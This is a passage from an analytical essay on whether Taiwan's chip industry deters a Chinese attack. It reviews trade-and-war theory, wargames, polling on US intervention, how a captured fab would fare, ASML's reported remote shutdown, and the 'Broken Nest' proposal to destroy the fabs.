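They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that the sociologist Charles Ragin developed in the 1980s for comparing more cases than one historian could study closely. The researcher first scores every case on a set of conditions, such as whether two states traded heavily, and on the outcome, here whether the crisis escalated. Cases with the same combination of conditions go into one row of a "truth table". For each row the researcher calculates its consistency, which in the simplest version is

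consistency = cases in the row with the outcome ÷ all cases in the row.

If ten crises share a combination of conditions and nine of them stayed below the level of war, the combination's consistency with restraint is 0.9, and the researcher would usually treat it as a reliable path to restraint. The researcher then removes conditions that make no difference. For example, if crises stay limited when value-chain trade is high, with or without an alliance, the researcher removes the alliance from the combination. Scholten and Pham use this method to compare value-chain trade with ordinary trade flows.

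They concluded that value chains "on the whole" promote peace and that bringing production home can unintentionally make peace less secure. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026), an essay about the study, puts the result more sharply, arguing that what states trade matters more than how much they trade. A large trade in something replaceable, such as commodity steel, gives a state less protection than a small trade in lithography optics that nobody else can supply.

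The result is weaker evidence for the silicon shield than it may seem. The study looks only at crises, so it leaves out countries whose trade with each other kept them from reaching one. It could therefore miss some of the peace that value chains produce. The comparison could also be distorted, because states that enter a crisis despite close economic ties may have unusually strong reasons to fight. The study is better evidence about how crises escalate than about why they begin.

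The effect of complex value chains is also hard to isolate because they spread mostly after the Cold War, when nuclear weapons, American military dominance and other changes were discouraging large wars too. In the crisis of 1995 and 1996, for example, China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan and then stopped. Taiwanese companies' heavy investment on the mainland could explain the restraint, but so could the two aircraft carrier groups the United States had sent to the area. A researcher can add such conditions to the table, but each addition splits the crises into more rows with fewer cases in each, and the results come to depend on where the researcher draws the line between high and low levels of each condition. The method also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it cannot show how much chip trade it would take to outweigh a claim to territory.

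### The chain behind the factory

Scholten and Pham also studied the chip industry, the part of their work most relevant to Taiwan. TSMC's most advanced production lines need ASML's EUV machines, which need light sources from Trumpf and optics from Zeiss, both German. Design software comes mostly from American firms, and many specialty chemicals come from Japan. All of these suppliers are necessary. Scholten and Pham call the arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together.

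They accept that if TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a reason to invade, because it could seize the factories and jump to the technological frontier. Defenders of the silicon shield often avoid this point. They think TSMC's reliance on foreign suppliers removes that incentive.

Removing the temptation to seize Taiwan for its chips achieves less than deterring an attack. In the inequality, the foreign suppliers bring g close to zero, so conquest recovers almost none of the chip trade, but Taiwan's political value, V, is unchanged. A government that wanted the island for its chips would give up, but one that wanted it for other reasons would still weigh V against only the access it would lose, qT, and the war's other costs.

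The size of that loss depends on what foreign suppliers still sell to China. They have never sold it EUV machines, because the Dutch government has not allowed it, but they do sell older machines, spare parts, software and chemicals that Chinese chipmakers rely on. Pham and Scholten cite estimates that China will have no working EUV machine of its own before 2030, so it has something to lose for some years yet. They worry that export controls shrink the loss by driving China to build substitutes, which is close to Copeland's argument. Their argument depends on the stated assumption that the risk of war is spread over the short and long term. An analyst who expects a war in the next two or three years could accept the rest of their argument and still prefer to restrict China now.

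Pham and Scholten's argument is also weaker against the forms of attack that China has rehearsed most. They say the deterrent works best against full-scale conflict. For a blockade or grey-zone pressure, they rely on foreign governments signalling clearly which Chinese steps would bring retaliation. Deterrence then depends on those governments' decisions, whereas an invasion would do much of the damage even if no government chose to retaliate.

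### A wargame in which restraint wears off

*Taiwanese Silicon Shield* (Harris, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Salve Regina University, uses a wargame to study the question. Keenan Harris adapted SIGNAL, a game about military posturing and nuclear escalation among rival states, which researchers designed to produce data for statistical analysis and which thousands of people have played. The new version, "SIGNAL: Silicon Shield", adds semiconductor production, so players must deal with changes in who makes the world's chips while they compete over territory and resources across several rounds.

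Concentrating chip production at one site changed how players positioned their forces and how far they escalated. Some had reason to use force to secure the site or deny it to a rival. In a preliminary analysis, Harris found that shielding delayed the failure of deterrence but made it more likely in later rounds.

Invented numbers can illustrate this pattern. Suppose that, without a shield, deterrence has a 10 percent chance of failing in each of six rounds. Peace survives three rounds with probability 0.9³, or 73 percent, and all six with probability 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. Now suppose a shield cuts the risk to 3 percent in each of the first three rounds and raises it to 20 percent in each of the last three. Peace survives the first three rounds with probability 0.97³, or 91 percent, but all six with probability 0.97³ × 0.8³, or 47 percent. The shield looks very successful after three rounds,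 yet it makes war slightly more likely over all six. With a smaller rise in risk in the later rounds, it would still have been worth having.

The result fits Copeland's theory if players came to expect that they would lose access to chips, but other explanations are possible. Players who know a game is about to end have less future trade to protect, so they may take risks that a government would avoid. They also lose no real factories or relatives, and they are not Chinese leaders with a claim to the island that goes back generations. SIGNAL is about nuclear-armed states with invented territories, and its new chip rules reflect Harris's own analysis of Taiwan, China and the United States. A preliminary finding from one expansion of one game justifies little more than taking seriously the possibility that the shield is slowly weakening.

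The political scientist Roger Chifeng Liu reaches a similar view without a game in *Beyond the Silicon Shield*. He treats the shield as a changing mix of vulnerability and leverage, and warns against relying on it as a stable insurance policy. Governments that depend on Taiwan have good reason to reduce that dependence, and those that control key points in the supply chain can use them as weapons. Both kinds of behaviour change the conditions under which the shield worked.

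### The argument from Beijing's political aims

Many specialists think chips are irrelevant to whether Beijing invades, because it wants Taiwan for other reasons. Chien-Huei Wu, who studies supply chains at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, told Domino Theory that China would invade out of nationalism and national pride. Mark Liu, who chaired TSMC until 2024, said in 2023 that semiconductors would neither cause an invasion nor prevent one. Both men, especially Liu, have some interest in making chips less politically contentious, but their view is common among people with no stake in the industry.

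Denny Roy, a senior fellow at the East-West Center, developed the argument further in Asia Times in 2025. Roy thinks Xi or any successor would go to war if convinced that Taiwan was moving towards permanent separation, that this would cost him his right to rule, and that force was the only remedy. He points to two occasions when the Party accepted economic damage to protect its authority. In the early 1980s many observers expected China to let Britain stay in Hong Kong because the colony earned China so much money. Beijing took it back in 1997 and began dismantling its civil liberties in 2020, despite the threat to its economy. In 1989 the leadership suppressed the Tiananmen protests in front of the foreign press and accepted the sanctions that followed.

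Those examples show that the Party will accept losses to keep control, but they show less about how large a loss it would accept. Beijing recovered Hong Kong by treaty when Britain's lease on most of the territory ran out, and promised to keep its capitalist system for fifty years, partly to protect its economic value. The sanctions after Tiananmen were mild and mostly faded within a few years. Both events took place on territory that Beijing already governed or was about to receive without a fight. A war over Taiwan would bring far greater losses and a real chance of defeat.

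Political motives also fail to predict when a war would come. In March 2000, The Washington Post's *How China Will Take Taiwan* forecast that China would attack soon, citing a Chinese policy paper on Taiwan and Jiang's wish to make unification his legacy. No attack came. The silicon shield does not explain this, since China's forces were weak and American ones strong, but the failed forecast shows that a strong motive is not enough to predict an attack. Even when V is very large, an attack may not be worth making if p is small or C is high.

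The Diplomat's 2024 article grants that Beijing's aims are political but argues that the shield deters through the damage a war would do to the whole world economy. China exports to that economy and would suffer with it, whatever its reasons for attacking. A slump on that scale could threaten the Party's hold on power, so the economic damage could have political consequences. Roy concedes part of this, writing that the shield discourages a war for now.

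Dependence on Taiwan's chips gives Beijing a reason to wait, since a war would cause a shortage of processors. That reason matters when waiting looks acceptable, as it does when Taiwan has not declared independence and Chinese forces are still improving. In Roy's own scenario, this restraint would probably fail if Xi came to believe that waiting meant losing Taiwan for good. Peace would then be worth less to him for reasons unrelated to chips, and a shortage of processors would seem minor by comparison. On this reading, chips are more likely to affect the timing of a war that Beijing could put off than to stop one that it thinks it must fight.

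There is little evidence from the Chinese side to compare with these outside judgements. Asia Times quotes an expert who said in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Taiwan's only choice was to integrate with the mainland's chipmaking. The remark is propaganda aimed at Taiwanese readers, but it presents the industry as something to share after unification, not as a reason for Beijing to hold back.

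### Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a test

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the hardest recent case to reconcile with the view that trade prevents war. Russia attacked even though it sold most of its exported gas to Europe, depended on Western countries for technology and finance, and had faced months of Western threats of severe sanctions.

Pham and Scholten answer that Russia's trade was a weak deterrent because it could redirect its energy exports after the invasion with manageable disruption. It could also seize assets in Ukraine, such as farmland, gas and neon, that were useful without foreign suppliers. In terms of the inequality, Russia's T was small and its g fairly high, whereas for Taiwan's chips T is large and g is low.

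Their reply holds better for Russia's exports than for its imports. Russia also bought goods that it could not make, including aircraft parts, machine tools and advanced chips. Russian companies relied on TSMC to make their best processors, and TSMC stopped supplying them after the invasion. So Russia had the kind of chokepoint dependence that Pham and Scholten think restrains a state, including a dependence on Taiwan, and Vladimir Putin invaded anyway. Manageable losses after the invasion do not explain his decision to launch it either, since he had to decide based on what he expected beforehand.

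Russia's invasion of Ukraine can show only so much about Taiwan, for three reasons. First, Russia could doubt that sanctions would come, because the Western response to its seizure of Crimea in 2014 had been limited. If fighting stopped Taiwan's chip factories, China would lose their output whether or not any government imposed sanctions. Second, Russia could replace much of what it lost by buying through intermediaries, often in China and Hong Kong. China could not do the same for the most advanced chips, because smuggled ones also come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Third, Putin apparently expected to win within days, which made every economic cost look small.

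That last point weakens the case for the shield more than the other two strengthen it. A leader who expects a quick victory will also expect a brief disruption, and might hope to restart the factories within months if they survived. China would be making the same kind of guess about an island whose defences it has never tested. The loss of chips could be as severe as the theory requires, and Beijing could still ignore most of it when deciding whether to attack.

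Russia also tried to make itself harder to punish before it invaded Ukraine. It built up about $630 billion in reserves, though Western governments froze roughly half of them. China's drive to make its own chips could likewise make it harder to punish, whether or not Beijing intends this. It would lower T year by year, and foreign governments could not easily tell whether it was industrial policy or preparation for war.

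## Does dependence on Taiwan's chips commit the United States to its defense?

The silicon shield argument also concerns the United States, which has no defence treaty with Taiwan. For the argument to hold, American companies' need for chips would have to create some of the commitment to fight that the United States has to Japan by treaty.

### From American losses to Chinese caution

Let r be the chance, as Beijing sees it, that American forces would intervene. Let p₀ be the chance that an attack succeeds if they stay out, and p₁ the lower chance if they fight. Let C₀ be the cost to China of a war with Taiwan alone, and D the extra cost of fighting the United States too. Beijing's chance of success and expected cost are then

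p = (1 − r)p₀ + rp₁ and C = C₀ + rD.

Suppose a Chinese attack on Taiwan has an 80% chance of success if the United States stays out and a 40% chance if it intervenes. Raising the probability of intervention from 30% to 60% then lowers the attack's overall chance of success from 68% to 56% and doubles China's expected losses from intervention. If Taiwan's chips make American intervention more likely, they deter China both by denial and by punishment.

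For Taiwan's chips to deter an attack, they must make an American president more willing to fight, and Beijing must recognize this. The usual comparison is with Kuwait, which Addison drew when he introduced the idea of a silicon shield. Kuwait had a great deal of oil but no defense treaty with the United States. When Iraq seized it in August 1990, an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out within seven months. Oil was surely one reason for the intervention, but it did not deter Saddam Hussein from invading, and Taiwan wants its chips to prevent an attack.

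The comparison is also weak because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition could spend months assembling its army next door in Saudi Arabia. Oil fields also recover from war faster than bombed chip factories are expected to. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, yet Kuwait was pumping about as much as before within roughly two years.

### What AI adds to the American stake

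Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance for Washington more than for Beijing. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan. AMD's competing Helios system also depends on Taiwanese companies, and OpenAI turned to TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first in-house chip. Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term. Hsiao doubts that new American factories will make much difference before the race reaches a decisive stage.

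David Feith, a former technology official on the White House National Security Council, made a similar case at a Taipei forum in June. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that he dismissed rumours that the United States could do without Taiwan within 18 months. He expects it to need the island's hardware for many years if it wants to keep its lead in AI, and wants both governments to strengthen deterrence to protect that supply. The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) argues that a country determined to win the AI race cannot let its main rival control the industry the race depends on.

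These arguments describe what a president ought to care about, but Hsiao allows that American policymakers may not have realised it yet. A stake that Washington has not recognised is unlikely to deter Beijing. The government's actions have been mixed. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the chip supply chain. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* predicts that the initiative will deepen American and Taiwanese dependence on each other. But Pax Silica is an economic arrangement, which Taiwan joined as a "non-signatory participant", and five months after the launch Trump called arms for Taiwan a negotiating chip.

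### The case that chips are not worth a war

Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, has made the fullest argument against fighting for chips. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, accepts that losing Taiwan's chips would be very costly. An industry study he cites estimated that a one-year halt at Taiwan's foundries would cost them $42 billion in revenue and electronics makers worldwide $490 billion. Replacing the foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion.

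War with China would cost far more than a chip shortage. McCallion cites a RAND estimate that a year of severe fighting would shrink the American economy by 5 to 10 percent and China's by 25 to 35 percent. He asks how a government that finds a chip shortage too expensive to bear can accept a much more expensive war to prevent it. Deterrence, he writes, "is not an alternative to war", because a government that threatens to fight must prefer fighting once the consequences of peace become bad enough.

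McCallion also doubts that a threat to intervene would deter China. He argues that Beijing cares more about Taiwan than Washington does, and that it has spent decades designing its forces to fight the Americans if they come. The United States has tended to lose in its own wargames. Sending more forces to the region would take years, which could tempt China to attack before they arrived. He would rather ease tensions and use the time gained to spread chip production among allies.

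In a brief for a joint Brookings and RAND project, Kavanagh (2026) sets a very high bar for defending Taiwan, arguing that the costs and risks could be justified if the island's autonomy were of existential importance to the United States, so that losing it would severely damage American security and prosperity. People who think the AI race will decide which country leads the world may believe that Taiwan meets this standard. Specialists have not settled how important Taiwan's autonomy is to the United States. In *Adapting US Taiwan policy for a new strategic reality*, Hass and Blanchette (2026) list three main questions for the project, including whether that autonomy is a vital American interest or merely an important one.

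In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Lyle Goldstein (2026), also of Defense Priorities, welcomes TSMC's spending on American factories but fears that it will come to look like "a large bribe" that draws the United States into a war. He thinks protecting TSMC's plants in Taiwan cannot justify fighting a nuclear-armed China near its coast over interests that matter little to most Americans.

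Goldstein fears that dependence on Taiwan's chips could drag the United States into a war, while McCallion thinks chips are too weak a reason to have that effect. If Goldstein is right, Beijing should expect the United States to intervene, which is the deterrent Taipei hopes for. Pham and Scholten disagree with Goldstein about the American factories, since they expect the United States to be less willing to defend Taiwan's chips if it makes enough of its own.

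### Defending factories that a war would ruin

Suppose a war would destroy Taiwan's chip factories whether or not the United States joined it. Once China attacked, Americans would lose the chips either way, and fighting China would add further losses. A president who cared only about chips would therefore stay out.

The calculation is different before an attack. Say China attacks with probability a if Washington makes no promise to fight, and with a smaller probability b if it makes one and means to keep it. The promise is worth making, for chips alone, if

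b(L + K) < aL, which means b/a < L/(L + K).

The promise has to cut the risk of war by more than four-fifths if K is four times L, but only by more than half if K equals L. McCallion's comparison of costs therefore does not settle the question, because a threat that prevents war does little harm, even if carrying it out would be terrible.

His numbers are also out of date. For an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, RAND's range is $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion, or three to six times the electronics makers' loss. But TSMC alone had sales of about $122 billion in 2025, nearly three times the figure the study used for all of Taiwan's foundries. If the electronics makers' loss grew in proportion, it would now be about $1.4 trillion, close to the bottom of RAND's range. This comparison is crude, since the chip loss is worldwide revenue and the war loss is American output. It also leaves out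 deaths and the possibility of nuclear war, which are the best reasons to think K is still much larger.

The harder problem is credibility. Chips give a president a good reason to threaten war but almost no reason to follow through, since a war would probably destroy the chip plants, and Beijing can see this. The United States had the same difficulty in the Cold War, when it promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons that would have devastated the region. It made that promise more believable by stationing hundreds of thousands of soldiers there, who would have been fighting from the first day, but it has no bases in Taiwan.

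If China blockaded Taiwan and left the factories intact, American ships could restore the chip supply by reopening the route, so chips would give a president a reason to act even after China had moved. The argument that chips would lead the United States to intervene is most believable in this case, although a fight over the blockade could turn into a war that wrecks the factories. China could also weaken this reason to intervene by letting AI chips through.

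A quick Chinese victory that left the factories standing would be worse for the silicon shield. If Beijing offered to keep selling chips to the United States if it stayed out of the war, American dependence would be a reason not to fight. China could keep that promise only if it could run the factories, but a president could be tempted without being sure that it could.

If chips alone cannot make the promise believable, something else must. Swaine (2025), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, another think tank that favours restraint, warns that the United States could lose the confidence of its allies in Asia and beyond if it gave up its commitment to Taiwan. A president would still have this reason to fight after an attack had begun, even if every factory on the island were destroyed.

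### How Taipei makes its case

Taiwan's leaders use both kinds of argument. In November 2026, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* titled "America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan". According to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026), Lin called Taiwan an "indispensable" partner and stressed that it was not a competitor. The State Department replied by praising Taiwan as the fourth-largest trading partner of the United States and welcoming TSMC's American factories, a total investment of $265 billion, but nothing in this exchange commits Washington to fight.

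Lin's deputy, François Wu, had argued differently in September, after Xi reportedly pressed Trump to delay the $14 billion arms package. Wu said that supporting Taiwan's democracy and self-defense served American and international interests, according to Focus Taiwan's *Support for Taiwan self-defense, freedom aligned with international interests* (2026). This argument holds wherever chips are made, which is useful for a government whose largest company is building abroad. Still, Taipei continues to treat its factories as protection. When Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed in September 2025 that Taiwan move half of its chipmaking to the United States, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun refused. Asia Times linked the refusal to a belief among Taiwanese people that the world's reliance on their chips helps keep them safe.

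History supports Wu's argument, because American interest in Taiwan's security predates the island's advanced chips. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act eight years before TSMC existed. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2025), who calls the shield a myth that works against Taiwan, says the United States had wanted to keep the island out of Communist hands since 1945. That date is too early, because in January 1950 President Truman said publicly that American forces would not intervene, and he reversed himself only when the Korean War began that June.

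Relying on the silicon shield may also weaken Taiwan's own defences. The National Interest's *The ‘Silicon Shield’ Is a Danger to Taiwan and America* argues that the shield invites Taipei to "seek security in vulnerability", trusting its customers to rescue it. McCallion thinks this belief has probably helped to keep Taiwan's defence spending low. Feith, who wants the United States to do more for the island, also complained that Taiwan spends too little for its wealth and the danger it faces. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes a government now relying on drones as well as chips. Drones would help to defeat an invasion whether or not the United States intervened.

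### Would Americans fight?

Polls on whether the United States should fight for Taiwan give very different answers depending on the question.

| Poll | What respondents supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan Institute, June 2025 | Military action if China invades or blockades Taiwan | 70% |
| Reagan Institute, late 2025 | Committing US forces if China invades | 60% |
| Reagan Institute, late 2026 | Being willing to use force to defend Taiwan | 70% or 73% |
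| Chicago Council, latest | Sending troops if China invades | 38% |
| YouGov and ReThink Media, late 2026 | Military aid to Taiwan | 35% |
| YouGov and ReThink Media, late 2026 | Sending troops | 11% |

Of the two figures for late 2026, the 70 percent comes from Epoch Times' *美民調：7成支持必要時動武保台* (2026) and the 73 percent from SETN's *73%美國民意挺武力護台 美議員：台灣抗敵意志是關鍵* (2026). The 60 percent comes from Bloomberg Government's *Americans Back US Military Fighting for Taiwan if China Invades* (2025). Haberler's *ABD anketinde seçmenlerin sadece yüzde 10'u Çin'i zayıflatacak politika istedi* (2026) reports that another 31 percent in the YouGov poll of 1,800 voters wanted to give Taiwan only diplomatic and economic support. Caixin's *美民调：仅11%选民支持美派兵介入台海 过半数认同承认中国全球影响力* (2026) reports the 11 percent who supported sending troops, apparently from the same poll. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing that the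 country should be "willing" to use force, and support seems to drop sharply when they can choose a milder way to help.

Only the Reagan Institute's June 2025 survey bears directly on whether mentioning chips changes people's minds. Support for defending Taiwan rose from 70 to 78 percent after respondents heard reasons to do so, with a ten-point gain among Republicans, the Taipei Times reported. Taiwan's place among the world's largest chipmakers was the most persuasive reason, at 71 percent, but defending allies such as Japan scored 70. That difference is within the margin of error of 2.5 points for the survey's 1,257 respondents (Reagan Institute, 2025).

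The 71 percent figure counts people who said the chip argument made them more likely to support defending Taiwan, as Focus Taiwan explained. Since 70 percent already supported defending it, most of them may have held that view before hearing the argument. The survey presented its reasons together, so the eight-point rise does not measure the effect of the chip argument alone. To measure that, a pollster would have to mention chips to one randomly chosen group and not to another. It would also help to tell a third group that the war might destroy the factories.

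American support for sending troops to defend Taiwan fell from 52 percent in 2021 to 38 percent in polls by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, according to 杨 (2026), in *美民调戳破台当局“协防”谎言*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Over the same period, AI made Taiwan's factories far more valuable to Americans. Other things changed too, including a war with Iran, so the fall does not prove that chips are irrelevant to voters, but any effect they had was too small to stop it. In a separate poll of 1,022 adults by the Council and Brookings, 67 percent called avoiding military conflict with China an extremely important goal.

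A president can order forces into battle without majority support, so these numbers matter partly because of how Beijing interprets them. 杨 presents the 38 percent as proof that Taiwan's government lies to its people about American help, and does not mention the Reagan Institute's 70 percent.

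## Could China seize the chip industry, and would threatening to destroy it deter an attack?

If Beijing believed the United States would stay out of a war, it might also hope to capture the world's best chip factories. That hope makes sense only if the factories would keep working under Chinese control. Most specialists think they would not work for long after an invasion, but it is less clear whether they would if China gained control without one.

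### What a captured fab would need

An advanced fab takes roughly three months and hundreds of steps to process a wafer, and a power failure can ruin much of the work in progress. After a conquest, China could probably restore power by itself, since it could repair the grid and bring in fuel.

Replacing the staff would be harder. In a study for the Bristol AI Safety Centre of ways to keep the fabs out of Chinese hands, Yadav and Reason put TSMC's workforce at about 73,000. They stress tacit knowledge, which engineers learn on the job and cannot easily write down. SMIC, China's largest foundry, could send its engineers, but they have never run a production line with EUV machines, which China cannot buy.

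EUV machines "quickly stop working" without spare parts from their maker, ASML, according to unnamed people quoted in a Bloomberg report that TechCentral carried in May 2024. TSMC does some of the routine maintenance itself, so its technicians could keep the machines going for a while if they stayed and cooperated. ASML also has repair centers in Taiwan. Its largest refurbishment center is in Taoyuan, but that center overhauls ASML's oldest surviving product line, according to an interview with the company's chief executive carried by Singapore's Economic Development Board, so it would be little help with EUV.

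Fabs also need ultra-pure chemicals, many of them from Japan. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern, spoils within months, so nobody can stockpile it for years. American design software would matter less at first, because a captured fab would already have the photomasks (the patterned plates used to print chips) for Nvidia's current products and could keep making those chips without Nvidia's permission. It would still need high-bandwidth memory from foreign companies.

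According to Tom's Hardware, Taiwan's National Security Bureau concluded in 2022 that there was no need to destroy the fabs, because China could not keep them at the leading edge without foreign equipment and materials. A Taiwan News columnist argued that sanctions would cut off those supplies and that rebuilding the whole supply chain inside China might be impossible.

Yadav and Reason doubt that broad sanctions would last. China could retaliate by seizing about $2.1 trillion of foreign investment on its territory, and some American partners refused to sanction even Russia, whose economy is much weaker. But an embargo on chipmaking supplies would need the cooperation of only a few governments, chiefly the Dutch, Japanese, German and American ones. Some of them already restrict what their companies sell to China, so this embargo would probably last longer than broad sanctions.

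### Switching the machines off from abroad

According to the same Bloomberg report, ASML can shut down its EUV machines remotely, and it told Dutch officials so when they met to discuss the threat to Taiwan. The report relied on anonymous sources, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The report described the shut-off only for EUV machines, not for the older ones that print simpler chips.

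McKinney (2024) wrote in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* that the Dutch government had practised using the switch. Bloomberg reported only that the Netherlands had simulated a possible invasion to assess the risks. Nobody has publicly shown that the switch would work in wartime.

McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, also pointed out that the command might not reach Taiwan, which depends on fifteen undersea fiber-optic cables. Ships from China have already cut the two that serve the outlying island of Matsu, apparently by accident. If China cut the rest before landing troops, ASML might have no way to send the command. The satellite service that Taiwan was then acquiring, OneWeb, has no links between its satellites, which makes it easier to jam than Starlink.

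ASML could avoid this problem by designing the machines to stop unless ASML regularly renewed their permission to run. There is no public sign that they work this way, and TSMC would have reason to object, since a broken cable could then halt its factories.

The switch may not matter much. Evertiq's *ASML* points out that the machines need many technicians, who would be unlikely to stay through an invasion.

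### How long output would last and what China could learn

China could make a limited supply of parts last longer by running fewer machines. Suppose, hypothetically, that it captured 100 EUV machines, each with a part that wears out after six months of use and that China can't make or buy. If it ran all of them, they would stop after six months. If it ran 20 at a time and took parts from the others, it could keep 20 going for 30 months (100 × 6 ÷ 20). In practice, whichever part or chemical ran out first would set the limit. A small output for China's armed forces might still last a year or two, but production at the volumes AI companies need would probably end within months.

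Older production lines would be more useful to China than the lines that make AI chips. Chinese fabs already run an estimated 350 immersion scanners, ASML's most advanced machines below EUV, so their engineers know how to operate them. Captured lines for car and appliance chips might therefore keep running much longer.

China would also gain machines to study. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that physical access could speed up learning about components and reveal some design choices, but would not give China ASML's relationships with its suppliers or the experience of making thousands of processes work together within tolerances often smaller than an atom. They wrote after the US Commerce Department told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied this,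 and the department has published no evidence.

Reverse engineering has already helped China somewhat. In December 2025 Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype EUV machine, partly by studying older machines. The prototype is far from being able to produce working chips continuously, but a laboratory with dozens of captured machines would have much more to study.

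The pseudonymous engineer lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, expects China to gain more. The essay argues that if ASML stopped servicing its scanners in China, a Chinese toolmaker could take them apart and collect operating data that ASML uses to improve its designs and that even the fabs cannot see. The writer is campaigning against a bill in Congress that would end the servicing, so may overstate the danger. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, however, thinks foreign servicing speeds up China's progress on its own tools. ASML would certainly leave Taiwan after an invasion, so if lithos_graphein is right, China would learn a good deal from the captured machines even after they stopped producing.

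Some of this knowledge spreads without a war. Jamestown Foundation's *Star Hostage* traced staff moving from TSMC's operations in China to sanctioned Chinese companies. Capture would give China a large one-time gain on top of what it already learns by hiring, and the benefit would come years later, in Chinese-made tools.

### Taking control without an invasion

China might get more out of the fabs if it never attacked them. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes a scenario set in 2027. For three months, the Chinese armed forces fire missiles and shells into the waters around Taiwan and make ships and aircraft stop in China for inspection. Insurers warn shipping companies away, and food and fuel run low. Xi personally promises TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments will get through, along with fuel for the power plants that serve the fabs.

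In one scenario, TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion during Chinese military exercises around Taiwan. Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51 percent of the company, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island once the sale closes. Without a sale, the exercises may go on for months. The stake would cost about $153 billion at the $300 billion valuation, but much more today because TSMC's market value has passed $1 trillion.

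Collins and Erickson consider a takeover without an invasion unlikely but very dangerous, because it would remove most of the obstacles to running a captured fab. The machines would be undamaged and the staff still at work. Foreign governments would need the chips, and there would be no invasion to shock them into an embargo. Collins and Erickson recall that Western countries were slow to sanction Russian oil for fear of the cost at home, and they think TSMC matters several times more. Beijing could keep selling to American companies, which would then lobby against confrontation.

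Several defenses against a Chinese takeover of TSMC have been proposed. Taiwan's government could take a "golden share" in the company, a special holding with a veto over any takeover, like the one Britain has in the engine maker Rolls-Royce. TSMC could give employees stock options that became void if a Chinese buyer took control. American regulators could try to cancel forced sales, and they would have some leverage because American investors held 41 percent of the TSMC shares traded in Taipei and 68 percent of those traded in New York. Taiwan's government has blocked Chinese purchases of chip company shares before. In 2015 the Chinese state-backed firm Tsinghua Unigroup bid for stakes in three Taiwanese chip testing and packaging companies, and all three deals collapsed after a national security review.

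These measures protect the company better than they protect the government. A golden share lets Taipei, rather than TSMC's shareholders, decide on a sale, which helps only while Taipei resists Beijing. If a blockaded government accepted Beijing's political terms, it could hand over control of the industry by law, without a sale.

To run the fabs, Beijing would still need the cooperation of their staff and of Washington. Collins and Erickson note that forcing people to do a job well is much harder than stopping them from acting. Staff could refuse to work or quietly sabotage equipment, and many of TSMC's executives are American citizens or have children who are. Washington could also ban sales of new tools to Taiwan, though this would reduce its own chip supply. Since both sides would lose from stopping the fabs, output might continue for years under an uneasy bargain.

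### The proposal to break the nest

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), published in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg could stay whole beneath a broken nest. The article started from a pessimistic view of the military balance. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told McKinney and Harris that the PLA aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond.

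They reasoned that if the attack would probably succeed, Taiwan and the United States should make victory not worth having. This strategy, called deterrence by punishment, does not require an American president to risk a nuclear war. China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, so losing TSMC would cripple its high-tech industries during a war. The damage would last for years, and the Communist Party would have to fear the consequences at home.

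McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy Taiwan's chip plants once an invasion was confirmed. The United States and its allies would offer refuge to chip engineers and prepare to evacuate them. Taiwan could also aim missiles at Chinese fabs, including SMIC's in Shanghai. They cited as a precedent Sweden's threat during the Second World War to wreck the iron mines that Germany wanted. They did not think the threat would be enough by itself, so they combined it with sanctions, preparations for guerrilla resistance, and renewed American assurances that Washington did not support Taiwanese independence.

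In the earlier inequality for trade and war, g is the fraction of the lost chip trade that conquest would recover. Destroying the fabs would reduce g to zero and so lower the value of attacking by pgT. If ASML and the other suppliers have already brought g close to zero, threatening to destroy the fabs adds little deterrence. The threat would therefore matter more for ordinary chips, which China might be able to keep making, than for AI chips.

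McKinney argues that g would not stay low, because Chinese engineers would eventually find a good enough way to run the machines, as they did with older lithography tools. He wrote in 2024 that assuring the world that captured fabs are useless is almost an invitation to take them. The disagreement is mainly about how far ahead Beijing looks. A leader who wants chips within two years would gain almost nothing from capturing the fabs, but one who thinks in decades might gain something, and only destroying the fabs would rule that out.

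### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Taipei would have strong reasons not to carry it out. Let s be the chance that Taiwan survives the war, F the value of working fabs to a Taiwan that survives, and H the harm Taiwan would suffer if China captured them intact. Destroying them makes sense for Taipei only if

(1 − s)H > sF, which means s < H/(H + F).

If F is nine times H, Taipei should wait to destroy the fabs until its chance of survival falls below 10 percent. By then Chinese troops might already hold them.

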